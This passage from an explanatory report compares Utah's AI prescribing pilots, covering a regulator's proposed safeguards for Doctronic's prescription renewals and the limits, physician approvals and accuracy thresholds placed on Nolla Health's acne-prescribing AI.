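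The Office's memorandum of 6 May recommended that Doctronic ask patients, on their first or second visit, to share their medical records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and that it record the reason if they declined. The State of Utah later listed better access to records and continuity of care among the pilot's improvements in slides for the board. A free appointment could be more useful than the AI to a patient whom Legion has rejected, since a clinician can change a dose or start a different drug.

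In the memorandum, the Office also proposed removing a clause from Doctronic's terms of service that said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice." The terms capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, and the Office proposed lifting that cap for claims over renewals. It also proposed extra questions or scheduled doctor's visits for patients on certain blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic. None of these drug-specific safeguards covers antidepressants, so the memorandum did little to bring Doctronic's psychiatric renewals closer to Legion's stricter conditions.

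### An AI that can write the first prescription

Utah's acne pilot offers treatment to people who have no prescription, which Legion's does not. In October, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that the state had added three AI pilots, including one for first acne prescriptions. Nolla Health, the company behind the acne pilot, charges from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

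Nolla's AI may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and gels such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, but no tablets. It must refuse or hand over patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne is severe. According to the Office, two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage. To reach the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, a lower threshold than Legion's, but its AI must also not have missed any case it should have stopped. Legion's reported benchmarks don't include a separate test for missed cases.

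Kious's objection about access would be much weaker against a service like this, because its patients do not need an existing prescriber. Extending the model to depression would be far riskier, because a first antidepressant can trigger mania in someone with undiagnosed bipolar disorder, while the wrong acne cream usually does no more than irritate the skin.
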